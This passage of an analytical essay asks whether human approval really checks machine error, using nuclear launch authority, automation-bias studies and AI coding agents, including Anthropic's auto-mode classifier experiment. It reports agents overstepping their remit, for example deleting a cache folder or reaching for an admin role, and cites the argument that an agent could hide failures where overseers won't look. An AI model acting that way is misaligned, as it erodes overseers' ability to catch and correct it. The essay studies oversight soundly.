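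Even if the 20-second figure is right, lack of time is only part of the problem. Checking the target's sex catches a woman whom the system marked by mistake, but for a man with no link to any militant group, the check scores zero on the earlier measure of oversight, however long it takes. The number of targets doesn't explain the hurry either, since one reviewer could spend nearly five minutes on each of 100 targets in an eight-hour day. The 20-second and 100-target figures come from separate articles and may not describe the same work, but they suggest that the pressure came more from superiors than from the machine's speed.

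Cutting staff can have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a targeting system called Maven, matched with 20 people a unit from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Twenty people have about a hundredth of the working hours to notice that a target is wrong.

Software companies now provide better data on this time pressure than armies do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged, with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, normally reviewed by a colleague before it is merged into the shared code. By April 2026 the company had roughly reached the target. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many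 requests, automated reviewers covered more requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved requests without comment.

Yet the share of requests that developers merged hardly changed, and neither did the share that they later undid. These two rates can't show whether the reviewers were still doing their job. Suppose 10 of every 100 requests are faulty, and reviewers refuse six of those along with four good ones. If hurried reviewers refuse the same four good requests but only two of the faulty ones, the merge rate rises from 90% to just 94%, while the number of faulty requests that get through doubles from four to eight.

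The revert rate might not reveal this either, because developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault in it. If they used to notice half of the four faults and now notice a quarter of the eight, they revert two changes both times.

The flat revert rate is fairly good evidence against a wave of obvious faults, but much weaker evidence against faults that take years to appear, such as security flaws. The flat rate may have a harmless explanation, such as automated reviewers catching what people used to catch, or AI-written code being better. But a constant rate on twice as many requests still means twice as many reverts. He and colleagues describe the company as an unusually favourable setting for AI tools, so other companies may have had more trouble.

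Human code review in public projects is under a similar strain. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined leading open-source AI projects and found more code but fewer human review comments per line, and far fewer still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Comments are an imperfect measure, since a reviewer can read closely and say nothing. But Bodkin and colleagues plausibly argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it.

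If a group of AI agents sends one approver 600 requests an hour, the approver has six seconds for each. If a proper review takes 30 seconds, the approver can review only 120 an hour, and the other 480 either join a growing backlog or go through unread. An approver who reviews a random 120 and approves the rest will catch at most 20% of the errors, even with perfect judgment and no fatigue. Five approvers could review every request, as could one if the agents sent a fifth as many. Agents can usually wait for an answer, so the organisation nearly always creates this shortage of time itself and can end it.

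### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People with enough time may still show automation bias and follow a machine despite evidence against it. Skitka's *Automation* distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, from commission errors, in which they follow a machine's wrong instruction without checking other information or despite contrary information.

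Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Both tendencies reduce the approver's score, because automation bias lowers the share of wrong proposals that the approver refuses and algorithm aversion raises the share of right proposals that the approver refuses. Telling people to be more sceptical may only replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

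Time pressure and deference to machines have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to failures in the automated system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to an established practice of relying on automatic settings. But stress and haste don't always make people defer to machines. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgment.

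The same person may defer to a machine in one case and distrust it in another. In a simulated nuclear crisis described in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026), workshop participants tended to trust the AI when it supported what they already thought and to dismiss it when it didn't. This is an impression from group discussions, not a measurement. If leaders behave the same way, a president's response to a warning would depend more on his expectations than on whether the warning was wrong. He would accept a false warning if he expected an attack, and might reject a true one if he didn't.

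### Three experiments with AI advice

In the undergraduate thesis *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao tested 113 people in a simulated crisis where the AI's advice conflicted with the evidence in front of them. Each participant read five fictional confrontations between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. They had a minute and 45 seconds per scenario to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI model trained on military data, but Tao controlled what it showed.

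After each of the first four scenarios, the participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group had an AI that was reliable throughout, and another had an AI that made one obvious mistake, rating a low-risk scenario as very dangerous. In the fifth scenario the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a strike. Among people without an AI, 8.8% chose to strike, compared with 31.4% of those with the reliable AI and 9.1% of those whose AI had made the mistake. That one mistake had apparently removed the AI's influence on the decision to strike, which matters for training.

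These percentages represent only 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the reliable AI runs from 5 to 41 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. No group received the same advice from a human expert, who might have been just as persuasive. Most participants (68%) reported no relevant expertise. Tao notes that the effect could be weaker in reality because leaders might take more care than people answering a survey, or stronger because they would be under more stress and might have years of good experience with the system.

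The participants had little reason to trust even the reliable AI. An adviser that is wrong half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of being right four times in a row. The AI also had no information that the participants lacked, since its assessment supposedly came from the same 25 indicators.

Tao gave the same scenarios to two older language models, ten times in each condition. With the reliable AI's advice, the strike rate rose from 0% to 90% for GPT-3.5 and from 0% to 40% for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 did not mention the advice when explaining five of its nine strikes. Newer models may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to use a second model as a check if it can see the first one's conclusion.

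Horowitz and Kahn used both AI and human advisers in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

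People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect here, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. But the main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better. When the adviser had been tested extensively, participants changed their answers most often for the human analyst, so a human adviser might well have swayed Tao's participants too.

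Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. About half the advice was right, so the rates are higher as a share of only the trials with wrong advice. After adjustment for differences such as sex, age and AI background, those rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

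The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public's rates were nearly the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning closer to what the system deserved. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so responding to it was sensible but could not have made the cadets more accurate.

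The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. This result is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds where the advice only confirmed the cadet's first answer. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and about 44% of rounds included AI advice, which comes to roughly 519 trials across all cadets. The analysis uses 516. If it does include those rounds, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

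The lower rate for wrong advice is more convincing, but training may not be the cause. Cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice compared with the public's 52%, although the difference in how the groups responded to wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The public survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Finally, cadets can check a wing shape by eye, while a president hearing about distant missiles cannot check the report that way.

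### Why reliable machines get less scrutiny

In one of Skitka's experiments for NASA, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate.

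Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet they averaged more correct responses overall. The middle row is the difference between the other two.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
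| 12 events where the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid led to about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer in the 12 cases where it failed. An average score counts all errors equally, but if the errors in those 12 cases were more than 1.8 times as serious as the others, the students would have been better off without the aid.

They underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was actually 94%. People can evidently rely on a machine even when they say it is unreliable.

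Skitka compared people with and without an automated aid. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. One reason is that people who check a very reliable machine seldom find an error.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are mistakes that would each waste an hour. Checking every request takes 30 seconds, or 500 minutes in total, and catches 18 of the mistakes. That saves 1,080 minutes, so checking is worthwhile. A better version of the agent makes only five mistakes. Checking would now save at most 300 minutes, less than the 500 it takes, so a sensible approver stops. All five mistakes then get through, compared with two under the old agent.

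For ordinary work this is worthwhile, since the approver saves 500 minutes and loses three extra hours to mistakes. But if one of the five would destroy something irreplaceable, the approver has stopped checking when checking matters most. Approvers who decide whether to check based on the average mistake will make this error unless something flags the requests where a mistake would be severe.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) examines how people come to follow wrong advice. It describes earlier studies in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, between 21% and 75% of participants followed it. Most of them had not checked all the readings that would have exposed the mistake, but some had seen the contradicting readings and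 discounted them. Manzey and colleagues also found people who looked at the readings without taking them in.

Making people open the evidence would therefore help with the most common problem but not with all of them. A failure of the aid also had a stronger effect on people than a run of good performance did, which fits Tao's single-failure result.

It may matter whether a machine reports a fact or recommends an action. Manzey and colleagues describe a study in which an automated aid helped pilots deal with ice on their aircraft. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only named the problem. But in their own experiment, with 56 engineering students, automation bias did not depend on how much of the work the aid did. The pilot study still gives some support to Hart and Goldwater's advice to separate the judgment about an attack from the response.

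### When deferring is rational

Deferring to a machine can be reasonable. Suppose there are two equally likely answers, and that in cases like the present one a system is right 95% of the time and an officer 80%, with independent errors. The probability that only the system is right is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, and the probability that only the officer is right is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. When they disagree, the system is therefore right 0.19 / 0.23, or 83%, of the time. An officer who always deferred would be right more often than one who never did, though the officer's sign-off would then add nothing.

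The phrase "cases like the present one" is essential. If the system is right in only 60% of unusual cases and the officer is still right in 80%, the system is right in 27% of their disagreements, and the officer should overrule it. A rational approver therefore needs to know when a case is unusual, and cannot learn this from a good overall record.

A president who believes the machine must still decide how much risk to accept. If launching on a false warning would be 20 times as bad as failing to launch after a true one, a president should launch only when the chance of an attack is above 20 in 21, or about 95%. A system that is 83% likely to be right falls short of that threshold. In Tao's experiment, a participant who believed the 67% estimate and struck would have accepted a one-in-three chance of starting a nuclear war against a country that wasn't about to attack. Participants who followed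 the AI's recommendation may have deferred to it on how much risk was worth taking as well as on the facts.

Deferring to a system sometimes serves only the operator's own interests. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who overrides a system will be blamed if the override goes wrong, while one who defers can blame the system. Incentives can also discourage deference. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. An organisation that punishes failed overrides but not careless approvals will get more careless approvals.

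An officer who believed a missile count on a screen while the radars showed nothing would be displaying automation bias. This would not be true of a president who had heard only the count and believed it, even if it was false, because the president would have no contrary evidence to ignore.

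## Human sign-off on AI agents in practice

People sign off on the work of AI agents at several levels, and someone whose approval is nominal at one level may be an effective check at another. A user can approve a single command, a plan for a whole task or a finished product. Before that, the company that made the underlying model had to approve its training and release.

### From a single command to a new model

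| What the person approves | What they usually see | Who prepared it |
|---|---|---|
| A single command | The command, sometimes with a short explanation | The agent |
| A plan | A summary of the intended steps | The agent, working from the user's request |
| A finished product | Changed files, test results and a description | The agent, with some checks from colleagues and other software |
| Training or releasing a model | Test results and risk assessments | Company staff, outside testers and sometimes other AI models |

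Approvers get the least information when an agent asks to run a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. Users get fuller displays for plans and file edits, where the software can show what would change. Even a user who understands a command may not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports of trouble that the paper examined. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had given the user too little information (a few reports involved both).

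A plan is easier to judge because it describes the work in ordinary language, which users can compare with what they wanted. But it leaves out many of the details that make a step dangerous. "Clear out temporary files and rebuild" would have looked like a sensible plan for the agent that deleted the cache folder, even if the folder had held the only copy of the customer records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do next.

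Someone approving an agent's finished product can test it, but any harm the agent did while making it has already happened. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the user of a coding agent has both the code and the agent's actions while writing it to check. Reading the code carefully would not reveal that the agent had uploaded a private file while writing it. Reviewers may not read the code carefully, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which teams merged changes co-written by AI faster than purely human ones, with fewer recorded comments and reviews.

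The decision to train or release a model affects everyone who will use it. The people who decide have more time than a user facing a prompt, and they can order another test, but they know the model mainly through its test results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, evaluates every model it releases for signs that the model pursues a goal of its own, according to its article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An executive who approves a release based on such an evaluation has only nominal oversight of any fault that the tests would not reveal.

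### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. Its provider must supply it in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
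- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

This list doesn't require anyone to sign off on each action, so a person who watches the system and can stop it may be enough. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. If each person caught 60% of false matches and their errors were independent, the two would catch 84%. They would catch fewer if both were looking at the same blurred photograph.

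Article 14 calls for effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could supply good documentation, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and the overseers could still miss most of the system's errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a reviewer with 20 seconds for each case may know about automation bias but have no time to counter it.

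These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems intended for listed uses, which include employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure
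- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, describes the listed uses in terms of what a system is intended for. A general-purpose coding agent would therefore probably fall outside Article 14 unless its provider intended it for one of those uses.

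### Anthropic's experiment with planted commands

Anthropic also makes Claude Code, a coding agent that by default used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions for individual and team subscribers would start in "auto mode". In this mode, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and disallowed, replaces most of the prompts. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. To support the change, it published an experiment comparing the classifier with human approvers.

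Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

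The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same 3% rate, they would score about 0.11 on the earlier measure of oversight, and only 0.02 after 50 prompts. In an earlier test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff sessions, which would give it a score of about 0.89. These scores are rough because they combine figures from different people and different versions of the software.

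Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, and Anthropic infers that they look at plans more closely than at commands. They probably do, but the rejection rates for plans and commands would differ even if users read both with equal care, because nearly all commands are harmless, while a plan can differ from what the user wants in many ways. For example, a programmer may reject a plan to rewrite a whole module because they prefer a smaller change. The 39% rate therefore shows that users express preferences about plans, but it is weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous one.

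The experiment has several limits. Anthropic published it to justify a product change that it stood to benefit from, since it also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous", and people would probably catch even fewer subtle ones.

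No independent team is known to have repeated the experiment. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He also wants more independent confirmation, mainly of the company's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

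Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems did not flag. If they flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto sessions, for example, flagged sessions with such harm would make up about 0.6 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.7 per 1,000 auto sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer.

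The closest thing to an outside check, a separate experiment by Yan (2026), had a different result. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had an automated reviewer, and a third wrote its own rules beforehand. Compared with the group that wrote rules, the group that decided on each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the excessive actions, and the automated reviewer blocked 14.5 points more.

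The rule-writers blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, so the people who approved each action must have blocked about 60% and the automated reviewer about 54%. That difference is too small to show that the people approving each action did better than the automated reviewer, but they clearly did not do much worse. They also did far better than Anthropic's testers.

The two tasks differed in ways that could explain this. Yan's participants judged only 18 actions, described in plain language, and had just practised on examples. More than a third of the actions were excessive, so participants had good reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Everyday work with a coding agent is more like Anthropic's test than Yan's.

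### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to requests after approving many of them. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this description, but tiredness may not be the only cause. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, in which case the early and late groups contained different sorts of people. Testers who had seen 50 harmless requests could also reasonably expect the next one to be harmless. A break would help a tired approver but would not change that expectation.

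Many users of Claude Code had stopped reviewing commands well before the default changed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. For these users, a classifier adds a check where there was none. How it compares with human approval matters far more for users who still read every command.

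Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer AI agents' requests for approval. Their answers depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. Trust and time pressure affected how closely they reviewed the requests. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. A button that approves all later commands of the same type goes against this advice, because a permission given out of fatigue stays in force after the user has rested.

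### What the human added to the classifier

A company could keep both the classifier and the human, but adding the human would have achieved little in Anthropic's experiment. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives the other cells of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
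| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (11.0%). If either the classifier or the tester could stop a command, 110 (10.4%) would still have got through, so adding the tester as a human approver would have prevented about one more in every 175.

Part of the reason is that the testers caught few commands overall, only 13.6%. But they did even worse on the ones the classifier missed, catching 6 of 116, or about 5%. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, and both would have missed 9.5% of all commands. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too, so the testers were not a fully independent check.

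Six is a small number, so the 5% is uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 2% to 11%. The true range could be wider if many testers saw the same few planted commands, because the 116 misses may then come from only a handful of distinct commands.

The calculation also assumes that a refusal by either party is final. If users could overrule the classifier, and responded to its blocked commands as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937. The classifier and users together would then stop only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13%, a slightly smaller share than the testers stopped alone.

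This is close to a worst case, since people would probably be more careful with a rare prompt that followed a block. But the situation does arise in auto mode. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method but sometimes asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

### How the classifier decides

Anthropic concluded from this evidence that the classifier should take over routine approvals. A fluent explanation can win over human approvers, so Anthropic's engineers had designed the classifier to receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. It would not have received the sentence that reassured the programmer about the cache folder.

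The engineers also kept the classifier from seeing the results of earlier commands, because those could contain hostile instructions. It therefore could not have read a listing of the folder's contents either, and would have had to judge the deletion mainly by whether the user had authorised it. More recent versions receive some facts about the state of a project, such as whether a command would discard unsaved changes.

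Most actions never reach the classifier. The agent can search and read files freely and edit files inside the project, where users can review the changes later. The classifier checks riskier actions in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it processes the same material again with longer reasoning.

In the test on staff sessions, the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let more dangerous actions through. Of 52 real cases the engineers had collected in which an agent went further than its user wanted, the quick stage missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%.

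In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. So the classifier tends to fail at judging what the user meant, which a user asked to approve the action knows better than any program.

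Anthropic's testers had little chance to use that advantage because they were not working on their own projects, so the 5% they added may underestimate what attentive users would catch in their own work. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch such mistakes, but the collection cannot show how many they miss.

The agent and the classifier are also both Claude models, so the classifier could miss a mistake that comes from a misunderstanding they share. The experiment provides little evidence about this risk because the planted commands were not an agent's own mistakes.

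Anthropic's engineers wrote that the classifier is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes infrastructure. The August announcement still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for important changes to live systems.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and Ghosh, of the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi, of the research institute Data & Society, draw a different lesson from similar evidence about inattentive users. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared when the machine fails and they have to step in.

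Mitchell and colleagues describe a quick and a slow form of this decline with AI agents. Within a session, users have to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan, judge each request and anticipate its side effects, while the agent produces material faster than they can read it. As a result, they approve requests out of habit. Over a longer period, people who hand over the work lose the skill to judge it, and beginners may never acquire it.

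They also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Developers often use people's approval to judge how well an agent has done. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries and simplified plans, so training on their approvals would produce more of both and make it even easier for the next users to approve without checking. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on human judgments made a model's wrong answers harder to detect, which supports one part of the loop, but the loop as a whole is still a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide its failures.

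Anthropic's experiment gives some support to the quick form of the argument, but it measured single sessions and so cannot test the slow form. Evidence on the slow form comes largely from activities other than programming. One early study, for example, found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with the help of a language model. A programmer who stops writing code plausibly becomes worse at reviewing it, but an essay study is weak evidence of how fast that happens or how much it matters.

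One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that users evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Still, there are signs of adaptation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though the data don't show whether they step in at the right moments.

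Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but explanations take attention to read and can be wrong. The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such AI, and that training on the preferences of inattentive people could make AI less aligned. This is a good argument against dropping human oversight now, but it doesn't show that a machine reviewer would be worse than a tired person at spotting a dangerous command. Anthropic's figures suggest that the machine was better on the commands the company tested.

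Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to reviewers' working conditions more than to the approval prompt itself. Agents could group related actions for a single review, and software could check whatever needs no judgment. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have them practise without AI, and plant occasional errors to test whether they are still alert. Employers could also give oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that users may dislike tools that slow them down.

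### The work left for people

Under Anthropic's approach, users no longer approve most individual commands. They describe the task, approve the plan, say which services and storage the agent may trust, and review the finished code. They also answer the occasional request that the classifier passes back to them and directly review actions on important live systems.

This makes it more important that users state clearly what they want. In one case at Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing records tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked it because the role didn't match the request, but if the request had been vaguer, the classifier would have had less to compare the role against.

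People may not use the opportunity to set limits in advance. Yan's rule-writers could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the excessive actions back to them for a decision. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

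A refusal can also have less effect than the user intended. If a programmer refuses a command to delete the cache folder, the agent may reasonably propose emptying it instead. The second command does the same damage, and the programmer may review it less carefully. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach.

Under Mitchell and colleagues' approach, people would take a more active part in important decisions. They would approve fewer things but understand each one better, and their employers would protect the time and skill this takes. The two approaches overlap more than their conclusions suggest, because both would save human attention for decisions that need judgment instead of having a person click through hundreds of harmless commands.

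They differ on how removing routine approvals affects users. With fewer prompts, users may take each one more seriously. But if the classifier blocks three actions in a row after the agent has worked alone for two hours, the user has to decide about a task they haven't been following. Anthropic's experiment could not show how well users would decide in that situation, because its testers had been answering prompts throughout.

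## Does the nuclear case carry over to advanced AI?

A user who has let a coding agent work alone for two hours, and must then rule on an action that the classifier blocked, is in roughly the position of a president joining a launch call. Both know little beyond what they have just been shown. But the two cases also differ in obvious ways, and the resemblance matters only if it extends to whatever makes the approval weak. The argument from one case to the other goes like this:

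1. As a check on machine error, launch authority is weak when the president lacks independent evidence, time and readiness to refuse.
2. Sign-off on capable AI agents often meets the same three conditions.
3. Those conditions cause the weakness, and nothing peculiar to nuclear weapons does.

So sign-off on capable AI agents will often be a weak check on their errors unless the conditions change.

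By the earlier measure, a check is weak when the approver refuses wrong proposals little more often than right ones. To refuse a proposal because it is wrong, an approver must have access to evidence of the mistake, find it in the time available, and then act on it. These three conditions apply in sequence, so if we ignore lucky refusals, the share of errors caught is the product of the chances of success at each step. An approver with a 90% chance at every step catches 73% of errors. If one of those chances falls to 10%, the approver catches only 8%, so a single condition can make a sign-off nearly worthless. Fixing one condition may also achieve little. An approver with a 20% chance at each step catches 0.8% of errors, and unlimited time would raise that to only 4%.

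The argument above compares two people who approve what machines have prepared. Most published comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons have a different subject, so some of the usual doubts about the analogy don't affect this argument. Two examples are Fujimoto and Benz (2026), *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, and an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Both discuss what governments can learn about arms races and treaties. Fujimoto and Benz defend the nuclear analogy because the dangers are of similar size, rival powers have a long record of verifiable nuclear agreements, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas of deterrence. They admit that no historical analogy captures AI fully. The Modern War Institute essay grants the comparison only "partial utility".

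### What launch authority is for

The president was given sole authority to keep the use of atomic weapons under political control, not to catch sensor faults. NSC-30, the 1948 National Security Council paper that reserved the decision to the president, called their use "a decision of highest policy" that had to combine political with military responsibility. According to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, published by The President and the Bomb, Truman was afraid that his generals would treat the bomb as an ordinary military weapon, when in his view its use was "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". He left the weapons with a civilian agency and never let the armed forces have more than nine complete ones.

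Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, follows the political scientist Paul Bracken in describing civilian authority as the "safety catch" on a trigger that the military might be too ready to pull. He thinks it worked, at least through the 1960s, when presidents several times resisted more warlike military advice. It would be unfair to call launch authority a failure because it is bad at a job other than restraining the military.

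Under the first premise, this isn't a failure, since the premise covers only machine error. But people now expect launch authority to do this other job too. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher writes that the president "remains the final check" on the military, the intelligence agencies and their machines. She worked on the 2024 commitment between Biden and Xi, so this is close to how at least one of its drafters understood it.

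To stop a third atomic bombing in August 1945, Truman needed only to know that another bomb would be ready in about a week, and to object. He had no data to check, whereas a president needs evidence that a warning is false to stop a launch based on it. Truman's control also didn't depend on anyone asking him first, because the military could not drop bombs it didn't have. A user who never gives an agent the password to a database has the same kind of control, which works even if the user notices nothing.

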